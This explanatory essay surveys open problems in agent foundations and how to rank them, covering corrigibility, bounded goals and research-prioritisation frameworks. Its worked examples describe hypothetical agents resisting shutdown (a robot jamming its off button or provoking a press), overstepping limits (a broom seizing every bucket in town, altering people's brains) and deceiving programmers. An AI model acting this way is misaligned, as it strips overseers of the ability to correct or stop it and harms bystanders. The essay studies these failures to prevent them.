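# Which open problems in agent foundations matter most and can be solved, and how to rank them

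## What agent foundations studies, and the question of which problems come first

Agent foundations is research into what agents are and how they reason and choose. Its researchers mostly describe an idealised agent mathematically and try to prove how it would behave. Most came to the subject because they were worried about advanced AI. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, the independent researcher Alex Altair (2023) says that people in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) use the name for formal foundations that nobody has built yet. He hopes for a theory that would do for agents what Newton's *Principia* did for moving bodies.

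The name "agent foundations" dates from 2016, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, added it to the title of a technical agenda it had published in 2014. The agenda had six supporting papers on corrigibility, decision theory, logical uncertainty, self-improving agents, realistic world-models and value learning. According to a later note to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI changed the title to distinguish the agenda from a second one it was about to pursue in parallel.

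### Why people worried about AI took it up

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) begins by observing that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and that an agent with a mistaken goal has reason to stop people from correcting it. It argues that testing alone will not show that a highly capable system is safe, because the system may find strategies that no test covered. It gives the example of a 2002 experiment in which a search algorithm had to design an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks of its circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features of the board that seemed relevant would never have produced that design.

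So Soares and Fallenstein want a formal account to go with the tests, one that states exactly what problem the system should solve and explains why this particular system solves it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but they argue that work on stating the problem can begin now, and chess shows what that might look like. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the ideal solution, a search through the tree of possible moves. No computer can build the whole tree, but engineers need the idea of it to explain why a practical chess program ought to work, and nobody yet has a comparable idea for general intelligence.

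Researchers disagree about whether it ever will. Altair's *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025) compares the field to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out by thought and proof. Altair says that experiments on existing AI models would not help with his own questions. A commenter on the post objects that computation may be unusually easy to formalise. The commenter adds that researchers can also check their theories against humans and current AI models, and that a theory that explains nothing about either is unlikely to work for the systems that matter. The objection has force, since Altair himself writes that the field is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. People in the field also disagree about how much is missing. In *We are confused about agency* (2026), Cole Wyeth describes the claim in his title as a way of signalling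 membership in the field's culture, usually offered as a reason to delay AI, and says he is unsure whether it is true.

### Six terms

An **agent** is, roughly, something that has a model of the world and acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Altair's working definition, which is just as loose, is an entity that does "something like" maximising a utility function, with something like a world model and something like a boundary. For example, a delivery robot in an office building has a map, receives camera images, sends commands to its wheels and picks the corridors that get parcels to desks. A ball rolling down a hill also ends up somewhere predictable, but it has no map, and a good definition should let us work out how much that matters.

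A **preference** ranks two options. The robot prefers a delivery at noon to a delivery at one o'clock if it chooses the noon delivery when it can have either. If it ranks the two equally, it is indifferent.

**Expected utility** puts numbers on preferences so that an agent can handle risk. Say a noon delivery has a utility of 10, a delivery at one o'clock 6, and a parcel that never arrives 0. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average over its possible outcomes *o*, weighted by their probability:

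EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The lift gets the robot there by noon four times in five and otherwise strands it for the day, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The ramp always gets it there at one o'clock, which is worth 6. A robot that maximises expected utility therefore takes the lift. If the lift worked only half the time, its expected utility would be 5, and the robot would take the ramp. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces the idea of maximising expected utility from Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 replaced money with an inner quantity called utility, to the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and then into early AI, which came to measure a machine's intelligence by how well its actions could serve its objectives.

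**Logical uncertainty** is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, but that one has not yet computed or proved. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box with one chute going in, two coming out, and a very complicated chain-reaction machine inside. Someone with the full blueprint has every fact needed to determine which chute a ball will come out of, but may still have no idea which it will be, because working it out takes too long. Standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows how the machine works also knows where the ball will come out. Yet almost all practical reasoning involves logical uncertainty, including any reasoning about the effects of a complicated plan.

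An **embedded agent** is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sits outside it, affects it only through the controller and can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no controller, and her choice of action is itself a fact about that world. She is too small to store a complete model of her surroundings. She is also made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can modify her own mind, and parts of it can come to work against her. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known theoretical model of an ideal agent, is like Alexei. It weighs every computable environment it might be in, which no computer could do. The delivery robot is like Emmy, because a complete map of the office would have to include the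 robot and the map it stores.

**Corrigibility** is an agent's disposition to let its operators correct, change or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. The everyday word is close to the technical one: *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible machine to an employee who never adjusts to criticism. The definition most of the field works from is that of Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who set at least four conditions:

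1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least to notify the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

An agent that maximises expected utility will usually fail these conditions. Suppose the robot expects a utility of 8 from continuing its round, and there is a 50% chance that the office manager will press its shutdown button. If a shutdown has a utility of 0, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4. Jamming the button takes a little time, which lowers the robot's utility by, say, 1, so jamming is worth 7 and the robot does it. Its builders could try raising the utility of a shutdown to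 20. Leaving the button alone is then worth 14, but misbehaving so badly that the manager is sure to press it is worth 20.

At a payoff of exactly 8, neither trick is worthwhile. But the builders would have to find that figure, and it changes whenever the robot's prospects change. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that when an agent can influence the button by giving up some payoff, it has an incentive to prevent the press if the payoff for shutdown is too low, and to cause one if it is too high. They examined several ways to balance these incentives and reported that none had yet met all their requirements.

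The shutdown button problem is a smaller version of the larger problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes the two, because an agent that reliably switches off on request could still fail the condition on deception, the one on repair, or the fourth condition.

### A dialogue about the field, and a complaint

The question of which problems to tackle first comes from an exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this research appears. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* (November 2023), Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott assumed that the field is valuable and discussed how to strengthen it. They took the field to include more than MIRI's original mixture of logic and decision theory.

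MacDermott argued for the work in three steps. Most accounts of how AI could go wrong involve agents that pursue goals people don't want them to pursue. Existing formal theories of agency don't help much with that problem. Better theories look achievable, mainly because so few person-hours have gone into finding them. He expected the last step to be the controversial one, and it is also the weakest, because a lack of effort can explain why nobody has found a better theory without giving much reason to think one exists.

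Most of the conversation was about people and money. The three asked one another what they would do with two capable full-time staff and $500,000. MacDermott proposed a "Reverse MATS", named after a programme in which senior alignment researchers mentor newcomers. A junior person who knows the alignment literature would work as a research assistant to an established academic in a field such as information theory, and the two would look for a connection between that field and alignment. Ammann doubted that junior researchers should be central to the scheme. She had also seen people become absorbed in puzzles about agency and lose the link to AI risk. Gietelink Oldenziel wanted to bet on a broad range of very specific projects, as a venture capitalist does. He said that academics come for ideas, not money, and need to see that a problem is tractable, interesting and suited to the methods they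 already have.

Persuading an academic that way requires a problem to show them, and the three ran out of time before proposing one.

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, complained in a May 2024 comment that the participants had discussed mentorship, grants and how research works in general, but nobody was looking at the technical problems. He thought that all efforts to build a field depend on how important and tractable its problems are, even in a field still searching for its basic framework. In his view, researchers with many viewpoints first develop a sense of which problems matter, then try many approaches until one proves its worth by solving a good number of those problems. He thought waiting for newcomers with wholly new agendas was more helpless than the situation called for.

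He sketched the dialogue he would rather have read. It would open with the most important problems in agent foundations, as specifically as the participants could state them, with "important" in the mathematician Richard Hamming's sense, which includes tractability. He offered three examples:

- **Goals with limited scope.** These are goals whose pursuit stays within bounds of time, resources, effort or side effects. Someone who sets out to make a cup of tea makes it and stops. Kwa pointed out that people have such goals all the time and that nobody knows what they are, formally speaking. He could not yet state exact requirements for a solution, but thought one could help with corrigibility, or with measures of how much an AI system disturbs the world around it.
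- **A model of agents with the properties of logical inductors, and more.** A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit. It handles beliefs under logical uncertainty. Kwa wanted a mathematical model of a whole agent that keeps those properties and satisfies various other requirements too.
- **Corrigibility and capability of agents with incomplete preferences.** Such agents have gaps in their preferences: for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor are indifferent, which breaks the completeness axiom of standard utility theory. Kwa asked for further study both of how correctable these agents are and of how much they can do.

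He also asked which techniques had shown promise on these problems or on others of similar importance, and whether any had a good ratio of success to complexity. He named three to consider: infra-Bayesianism, a mathematically heavy theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the world; Abram Demski's ways of framing embedded agency; and shard theory, an informal account of values as a collection of drives triggered by different situations. He guessed that probably none of the three did. He also asked which problems would benefit most from people trained in machine learning, neuroscience, category theory or other fields, and he let participants say how far each problem satisfied their curiosity about what agents are. One author replied that he agreed and was open to a dialogue along those lines.

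Kwa gave his three problems as examples of what an answer might include, without ranking them or claiming that they were the top three. There are many other candidates. The 2014 agenda covers how an agent can learn about a world that contains it, how it can identify its goals after its model of that world changes, and how it can trust a successor smarter than itself. Demski and Garrabrant add the danger that an agent's search for solutions will produce smaller agents with different aims.

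Newer candidates are harder to survey because they are scattered across blog posts. LessWrong's index page *Agent Foundations*, in a copy that runs to early 2026, lists open problems about AIXI and work on infra-Bayesianism, on whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like internal structure, and on "natural latents", concepts that should stay stable across different agents' pictures of the world. In a 2023 agenda, Altair asks how to tell whether a trained AI system contains an agent at all, and whether a powerful optimiser can have an inherently limited domain. The second question is close to Kwa's first example, which came almost a year later.

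Corrigibility is on MIRI's 2014 list of problems, Demski and Garrabrant's 2019 list and, in a narrower form, Kwa's 2024 list. It may have stayed on these lists for ten years because it is important, which would be a reason to rank it higher, or because nobody knows how to make progress on it, which would be a reason to rank it lower.

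## Criteria for choosing a research problem

By a well-known standard from *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 2008), the transcript of a 1986 talk, a problem is important only if someone knows how to make progress on it. Corrigibility would not qualify if nobody does. Hamming described asking the chemists he ate lunch with at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were and, a week or so later, which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were at Bell Labs doing their work if it wasn't important and wouldn't lead to anything important.

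### Whether anyone has a way in

In Hamming's sense, a problem is important only if there is a reasonable way to attack it, however large the consequences of solving it would be. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them, because nobody had a reasonable way to start.

This rule helps keep people from spending a career on a grand but hopeless problem. It is less useful in a young field, where most of the work is finding an attack. Hamming also uses the word "important" loosely. Later in the talk he says that most great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and are still looking for an attack on them, though by his own definition those problems would not be important yet. The sensible reading is that researchers should work only on problems that have an attack, but remember the others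 and check whether each new idea helps with them. Corrigibility should at least be among the problems they remember.

He does suggest one way to find an attack. Scientists who can't solve a problem sometimes get an important result by studying why they can't. Someone who can't design an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone could likewise ask which assumptions about agents prevent it.

Soares and Fallenstein used a similar test when they chose the topics for MIRI's agenda. They wanted topics that were tractable, uncrowded, focused on alignment, and unsafe to leave to the AI systems that come before smarter-than-human ones. They considered a problem tractable if it was concrete and allowed immediate progress. Because they had no smarter-than-human system to study, they looked for questions that would apply to almost any such system, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred.

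The test of whether researchers can start on a problem today shaped Soares and Fallenstein's agenda. They name three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, specifying good goals, and getting the agent to help its programmers improve it. They call value learning vital, but four of their six topics concern reliability because it raised the most questions they could start on. That may have been the right decision, but the test tends to favor questions that resemble mathematics researchers already know.

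Tractability also depends on who is doing the work. In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, the biologist Uri Alon (2009) measures feasibility by the expected time to finish a project, which he says depends on the researchers' skills and their laboratory's technology. He warns that problems that look easy on paper are often hard, and that those that look hard are nearly impossible. New members of his lab may not commit to a problem until they have spent three months reading, discussing and planning, because a week spent choosing can save months or years. Anyone ranking problems for a whole field has to assume a researcher with suitable training, and readers then have to adjust the ranking for their own training.

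### What one more researcher would add

A problem may have a perfectly good attack and still not need another person, because fifty people are already pursuing it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* is the usual way to take account of this. The organisation gives career advice. It took over the framework from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving and developed it further, to help people choose between areas as different as global health and solar energy. But in 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* it recommends the same steps for comparing projects within one area, such as research into malaria or HIV. The framework has three factors:

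- **Importance**, which 80,000 Hours calls scale: how good would it be to solve the whole problem?
- **Tractability**, or solvability: if people doubled the direct effort on the problem, what fraction of what remains would they expect to solve?
- **Neglectedness**: how much effort is already going into it? The less there is, the more one extra person adds in proportion.

Their product is the value of extra work:

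good done per extra researcher = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra researcher)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is true by definition. As *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out, this means we can't learn anything about the prospects for future work from the equation alone. That information has to come from the estimates we put into it.

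Suppose 20 people are working on one problem, and doubling their number would solve an expected 10% of it. One more person raises the effort by 5% and so solves about 0.5%. Only two people are working on a second problem, which looks much harder, and doubling their number would solve an expected 2% of it. One more person raises the effort by half and so solves about 1%. If the two problems are equally important, a new researcher should choose the second, even though it is five times less tractable.

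Soares and Fallenstein reasoned the same way when they asked for uncrowded topics. They thought program verification techniques were absolutely crucial, but left them out of the agenda because an active community was already studying them.

The framework fits agent foundations poorly in several ways. One is that anyone can make a problem look better by defining it more narrowly. 80,000 Hours gives the example of malaria, which scores higher than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. Similarly, "a shutdown button for agents with incomplete preferences" will score higher than "corrigibility", partly because of its narrower wording.

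The effort going into a problem is also hard to measure. On the 80,000 Hours scale, a difference of two points represents a factor of ten. A problem with ten full-time staff gets 10 points for neglectedness, and a problem with one or none gets 12. The organisation is reluctant to give such high scores because even obscure problems usually have some group working on them. Without a thorough search, it assumes spending of at least $1 million. Nobody has a reliable count for most problems in agent foundations, and it isn't obvious whom to include. Economists have written about incomplete preferences for decades, and philosophers about counterfactuals, without considering AI. 80,000 Hours would leave this indirect effort out of the count and lower the tractability score instead, since those people will already have tried many of the promising approaches.

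Neglect is a reason to choose a problem only when other people have overlooked it or don't care about it. They may instead have had good reasons to stop working on it. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, yet few institutes study its causes, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard.

The last difficulty is that people usually estimate each factor separately and multiply the averages, which gives the wrong answer when the factors depend on each other. For example, a question may be equally likely to turn out shallow or deep. If it is shallow, a year's work has a 50% chance of solving it, and the solution is worth 2. If it is deep, the chance is 1% and the solution is worth 100. Multiplying the average value, 51, by the average chance, 25.5%, gives about 13. But the expected value of a year's work is only 1, because it is 0.5 × 2 = 1 in the shallow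 case and 0.01 × 100 = 1 in the deep case. Many questions about agency could turn out either way, so this mistake is easy to make.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

For most of these problems, nobody can estimate tractability even to within a factor of ten. In a 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a way to reason about problems whose difficulty is this uncertain, such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling a famous conjecture in number theory, or writing down a concrete description of human values.

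He supposes that every problem has a difficulty *D*, the amount of resources needed to solve it completely, and that spending less than *D* achieves nothing. Because nobody knows *D*, he spreads the probability evenly over its logarithm (a log-uniform distribution), so that *D* is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 100 and 1,000. He intends this distribution for cases where no tenfold range deserves more than about 30% of the probability. For example, if *D* could be anything from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years, there are four such ranges and each gets 25%.

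When people have spent *z* researcher-years without success, they know that *D* is larger than *z*. They cut off the part of the distribution below *z* and scale up the rest. If *y* is the upper limit, the chance that *k* more researcher-years will solve the problem is

P = ln((*z* + *k*)/*z*) / ln(*y*/*z*)

If the limit is 10,000 researcher-years and a problem is still unsolved after 30, the probability that ten more will solve it is ln(40/30)/ln(10,000/30) = 0.288/5.81, or about 5%. If it is still unsolved after 300, the probability that ten more will solve it is only about 0.9%.

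| Researcher-years already spent | Chance that 10 more solve it | Chance that doubling the total solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 9% |
| 30 | 5% | 12% |
| 300 | 0.9% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 58% |

Neglectedness matters most here. Increasing the researcher-years already spent from 3 to 300 cuts the value of ten more by a factor of about 19, while the chance that doubling the total effort succeeds changes by little more than a factor of two. This is the strongest support for MacDermott's argument from the small number of person-hours spent so far. The estimate is not very sensitive to the guessed upper limit. With 30 researcher-years spent, the next ten have an 8% chance of success if the limit is 1,000 and a 3% chance if it is a million.

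But the calculation assumes that a solution exists, which is also the weak point in MacDermott's argument. The 58% in the last row depends on assuming that somebody will certainly succeed by the ten-thousandth researcher-year. Cotton-Barratt also discusses a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit but requires an estimate of how quickly the probability falls. It too implies that the problem is solvable, and he admits that some problems will turn out to be impossible. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, was not convinced by his reasons for the Pareto distribution and asked for real examples to which the model would apply.

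Allowing for the possibility that a problem has no solution can greatly lower the estimated chance of solving it. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that no solution exists, and that otherwise the difficulty is log-uniform from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years. After 30 researcher-years without success, the chance that a solution exists falls to about 39%. The chance of solving the problem in the next ten researcher-years is then about 2%, compared with about 5% if a solution were certain to exist.

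Cotton-Barratt lists other situations in which the model is misleading. A project may include a long, predictable stretch of unavoidable work, or there may be a slow method that is sure to succeed. In both cases, the probability of success is concentrated around a known amount of work. One sub-question may contain nearly all the difficulty, so that solving the others barely helps. Sometimes people can also tell that a solution is far off, as with fusion, which nobody thinks another $100 today might complete. He also notes that decisions should depend on the difference the extra work makes, which is smaller if somebody else would have found the answer soon afterwards.

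The model works worst for problems that nobody has defined yet, because it requires that people be able to recognise a solution. Kwa's first example, goals with limited scope, doesn't meet that requirement yet, so there is no *D* to be uncertain about. Nobody can count *z* either, because it is unclear whether years spent on a related question count as years spent on this one. The model also gives no credit for making a vague question precise, which may be the hardest part. For example, it would give Shannon no credit for his description of ideal chess, because that description didn't win any games.

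Researchers also change targets along the way. Alon thinks that most projects start with a question and an expected answer, B, but soon go off course. Experiments stop working and every assumption seems wrong, a period he calls "the cloud". There the researcher may notice another problem, C, and if C is more interesting and more feasible than B, it makes sense to switch. A distribution over the difficulty of B is of little use to someone who will end up at C. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt considered areas that contain a wide range of problems, with a research field as his main example, which is closer to the choice people in agent foundations face.

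### Whether to follow curiosity

Alon plots problems by feasibility and by interest, which he defines as the expected increase in knowledge. He rules out any problem that is both less feasible and less interesting than another. The remaining problems form a Pareto front, along which more interesting problems are always less feasible. He suggests that a beginning graduate student pick an easy problem from the front, a postdoctoral researcher one that is both feasible and interesting, and the head of a new lab perhaps a grand challenge that divides into many smaller projects.

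He adds that interest is subjective, and he wants researchers to listen to their own interests, which are easily drowned out by their colleagues'. He suggests asking which problem they would work on if they were the only person on earth. He also trusts ideas that keep coming back for months or years over ideas from the past few days. This advice is for a lab whose purpose, as he describes it, is to bring out its students' potential. MIRI had a different purpose, and his question suits it poorly because it leaves out the other people AI might affect.

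People in agent foundations have argued about how much weight to give curiosity when choosing problems. Ammann, who had seen colleagues lose themselves in the puzzles of agency, wanted AI risk to have enough influence to steer the research. In the discussion under the 2023 dialogue, the LessWrong user aysja disagreed, arguing that the field needs more people who puzzle about agency, relative to those who reason backwards from an alignment goal. Nobody knows yet which concepts are right, so an early list of problems may build in the wrong ones. A list would also make people think alike when the field needs varied bets, and they might miss surprising facts about agency. As precedents, aysja cites Shannon, Darwin and Faraday, whose theories built on their earlier open-ended exploration.

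The precedents are weaker than they look, because nobody keeps a list of the people whose exploration led nowhere. Shannon is also an awkward example. He worked out information theory at a telephone company's laboratory, where he shared an office for a while with Hamming, who was working on coding theory and recalled that the subject was "in the atmosphere". But Hamming would have agreed with aysja about small beginnings. He thought that fame had made it hard for Shannon to work on small problems, and that great scientists often go wrong when they stop starting small projects that could grow into important ones.

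Altair thinks researchers should keep checking that their problems are useful but let curiosity guide their daily work. He compares agent foundations to climate science, where most researchers probably entered the field to reduce the harm from climate change and should keep checking whether their problems serve that purpose, but spend their days trying to understand the climate. He wants agent foundations researchers to study how having goals works, how stable goals are, and whether a system can optimise strongly within limits, and to leave the question of what humans want to another field.

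This seems right, as long as the check happens. Hamming reserved Friday afternoons for it, about a tenth of his working time. The check also needs a standard, so Kwa's complaint applies. He asked how anyone could be interested in agent foundations without some view on which problems are interesting. Aysja thinks the concepts come first and a list of problems can wait, whereas Kwa thinks we should judge a set of concepts by whether it solves problems that people already cared about. The history of chess programs supports Kwa's view, since Poe understood what it would mean for a machine to play chess more than a century before Shannon supplied the concepts. But nobody can yet tell whether a goal has limited scope the way anyone can tell who has won a game of chess.

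"Curiosity" can mean several things. As motivation, it is nearly indispensable. Hamming observed that people who don't become committed to their problem seldom produce outstanding work. Curiosity about a problem is therefore a reason for the curious person to choose it, but not a reason for everyone else to rank it higher.

Curiosity can also be evidence that a problem is worth studying. If a question keeps bothering someone who knows the field well, the existing concepts may not explain something. This evidence is stronger when people with different training arrive at the question independently than when they all picked up their interests on the same forum.

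It can also be a bias towards problems that are elegant or paradoxical. Another commenter in the same discussion compared agent foundations to non-Euclidean geometry because it studies a strange world in which agents know their own source code and perfect predictors exist. The commenter thought this world sheds light on decisions in ours, but was curious where the work would lead and not sure that it should be tied to AI risk. A reply objected that one of the field's major goals is to find theories that do without such assumptions. That suggests testing a problem by removing the exotic assumption and seeing whether any of the problem is left. If the puzzle disappears along with the perfect predictor, we learn little about AI systems from finding it fascinating.

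### Work that others will not do in time

Soares and Fallenstein's remaining criteria concern what would happen to a problem if alignment researchers ignored it. They wanted "focused" tools, which specifically help people build aligned systems, not just intelligent ones. Most AI research already aims at capability, and they feared that powerful systems would arrive long before the means to use them safely. In agent foundations, it is hard to separate alignment tools from capability tools, because a good theory of how agents reason might also help someone build more capable agents.

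They also looked for work that people could not safely hand over to an AI. A capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor at first, and most agents would want to see better. But nobody should entrust research on error tolerance to a system with reasons to deceive its programmers. Soares and Fallenstein add that it is risky to delegate a task before understanding what it is. Someone who understands ideal Bayesian inference, the standard theory of how evidence should change beliefs, could ask a machine for better and better approximations to it. Someone without probability theory could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would struggle to judge the answer. If they are right, people should state the question themselves, and a precise conjecture is safer to delegate than a vague worry.

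A more recent argument is that researchers should prioritize problems that decision-makers overlook or struggle to understand. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai (2025) argues that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, while a problem they understand remains open, so solving a legible problem brings deployment closer and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Work on legible problems may therefore have little value or even do harm, much as work on AI capabilities might. Work on illegible problems avoids this drawback and is probably more neglected, since researchers and funders have the same blind spots. Dai thinks the best option is to make an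 illegible problem legible, which is almost as good as solving it because leaders will then delay deployment.

Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". One contract is weak evidence, and another commenter observed that the systems of the time were not very dangerous. Dai answered that the argument still holds if one replaces "legible problems" with whichever problems are likely to delay deployment. That fixes the logic, but someone then has to identify those problems.

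Another reply challenged the phrase "all else being equal". A problem often becomes legible because people can demonstrate it in an experiment, and at that point they can also test solutions. Work on the problem may be most valuable then, even though more people will be doing it. Dai himself describes an objection, which he associates with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that legible problems can be stepping stones, since aligning today's models may teach people what they need to know to align much stronger ones. Dai responds by asking whether there are still less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

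Readers also asked for examples. Dai had left them out because he thought most people would fail to recognise a truly illegible problem as a problem. He later published a list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, which includes the concentration of power after human-level AI arrives and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy. One commenter replied that most such philosophical problems could wait until after advanced AI arrives, provided that the AI was corrigible. If so, work on corrigibility in agent foundations is valuable even to people who care mainly about other problems, because it gives them more time to solve them. But somebody would still have to decide when and how to correct the AI, and the same commenter worried that public pressure could replace right answers with wrong ones.

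Another reader of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* thought that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had already stated the core idea in 2023. Shlegeris imagines a lab that is close to deploying a transformative AI and handling alignment as intelligently as it can, and asks what technical research he could do now to improve its plan. The reader took this to mean looking for problems that labs don't see yet but will see by the time they need the answer. This is a more useful form of Dai's criterion, because almost everything in agent foundations is illegible to a minister or a chief executive, so illegibility alone hardly distinguishes its problems. They differ in whether a result would arrive in a form that somebody could use or understand. For example, a proof that a whole class of agents will resist shutdown can change a decision even if nobody has a solution.

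### Four questions to ask of each problem

What is usable in all these standards comes down to four questions.

1. **What would a solution give?** The answer should name who would use the solution and for what. It should also allow for the chance that other researchers, or AI systems that people can trust with the work, would produce it anyway.
2. **What is the next provable or testable step?** This is Hamming's attack in a stricter form. It should be a theorem, a counterexample or an experiment whose outcome could count against the approach. For a problem without a definition, the step may be a proposed definition together with a list of cases that it has to get right.
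3. **How much have people tried?** A rough number of researcher-years helps, if there is one. The reasons why earlier attempts failed help more, because they show whether another ten years would repeat them.
4. **What would it teach about agents?** This gives curiosity its due as evidence. A result that explains why agents of many kinds behave as they do is worth something even if no engineer ever builds on it.

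Nobody can reliably quantify most of the answers, so multiplying them would make the result look more precise than it is. Alon's method needs only comparisons, since it crosses out any problem that does worse than another on all four questions. Choosing among the rest takes judgement. The fourth question should count most for problems that nobody has defined yet, because a researcher who takes one on will probably end up solving a different problem.

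## Goals with limited scope

Giving an agent goals with limited scope is one of these undefined problems. Someone watering their plants before a holiday fills a can, waters each pot and leaves. Hardly anyone also pays a neighbour to guard the pots, though this would make it slightly more certain that the plants get enough water. An agent that maximises expected utility might well do so, because maximising tends to remove the limits on even a modest goal.

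Much of the early work on the problem concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as people can. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) asks for an AGI that people can safely tell to paint all the cars on Earth pink. It should paint the cars and do nothing else. It shouldn't paint every other object in case some of them count as cars, or build self-replicating painting machines that carry on afterwards. It also shouldn't try to keep its impact low by altering people's brains so that nobody notices the new colour.

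Yudkowsky contrasts a task-based AGI with a "Sovereign", an AGI that pursues long-term goals on its own initiative. According to *Task AGI*, the task-based kind may be easier to make safe. It can ask its users questions before and during a job, and it needs only as much power as the job requires. Describing how to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other side effects is hard, but it may be simpler than describing everything people value. *Task AGI* rates the improvement as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One drawback it lists is that the people who give the orders face temptation for as long as they use the system.

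### Five kinds of limit

The usual example comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Mickey could have limited the job in at least five ways, but none fully solves the problem.

| Limit | An order to the broom | What the order still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Finish by 1 pm | Damage that begins before 1 pm and lasts |
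| Resources | Use one bucket and the nearest well | Fetching water without a break |
| Effort | Stop searching once a plan is good enough | An easy plan with terrible results |
| Side effects | Change nothing except the water level | Endless work to remove the last tiny change |
| Domain | Act only inside the workshop | Wrecking the workshop |

The article *Task (AI goal)* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. The definition doesn't cover side effects, which need a separate limit.

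An agent also needs limits on both its effort and its side effects, because either limit can fail without the other. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an agent that tries as hard as it can to have a low impact. It searches through strange extremes to improve the twentieth decimal place of its impact score, so it is likely to find any flaw in the definition of impact. An agent that doesn't try very hard is less likely to find such a flaw, but without a limit on impact it may choose an easy plan that does enormous damage. The aim is an agent that gets its impact fairly low, judges that to be good enough, and stops trying to lower it further.

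### Why a modest utility function is not enough

Suppose the broom gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full at 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. This goal looks modest because it concerns one cauldron and one deadline, and no outcome is worth more than 1.

The broom has two plans. The ordinary plan is to carry water from the well, and it succeeds with probability 0.99. The other plan is to seize every bucket and well in town, station guards around the cauldron and keep topping it up, which succeeds with probability 0.999. Their expected utilities are:

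EU(ordinary) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

EU(seize) = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999

A broom that maximises expected utility therefore seizes the buckets. The utility of any outcome is capped at 1, but the broom ranks plans by their probability of success, and a careful reasoner is never completely certain of success. The broom's camera may be faulty, or its memory of filling the cauldron may be wrong. One more bucket always makes success slightly more likely, so there can be an endless series of plans, each slightly better and more laborious than the one before.

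Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, identifies two faults in Mickey's instructions to the broom. Mickey left most of what he cares about, such as a dry floor, out of the objective. He also told the broom to maximize the expected score, which makes a bounded goal open-ended, so even small omissions can have large consequences. Fixing only the first fault would mean listing everything Mickey values.

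A natural response is to make the broom a satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility clears a threshold, say 0.95. It can pick the ordinary plan and stop, because a better plan would not satisfy the rule any more fully. Arbital counts this as a task, with the caveat "we think". But seizing the buckets, with an expected utility of 0.999, also clears the threshold, so the rule permits that too. The broom will carry out whichever acceptable plan its search happens to find.

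The rule also permits the broom to replace itself with a maximiser, which would easily clear the threshold. The field calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer approves of its own way of choosing but also approves of others.

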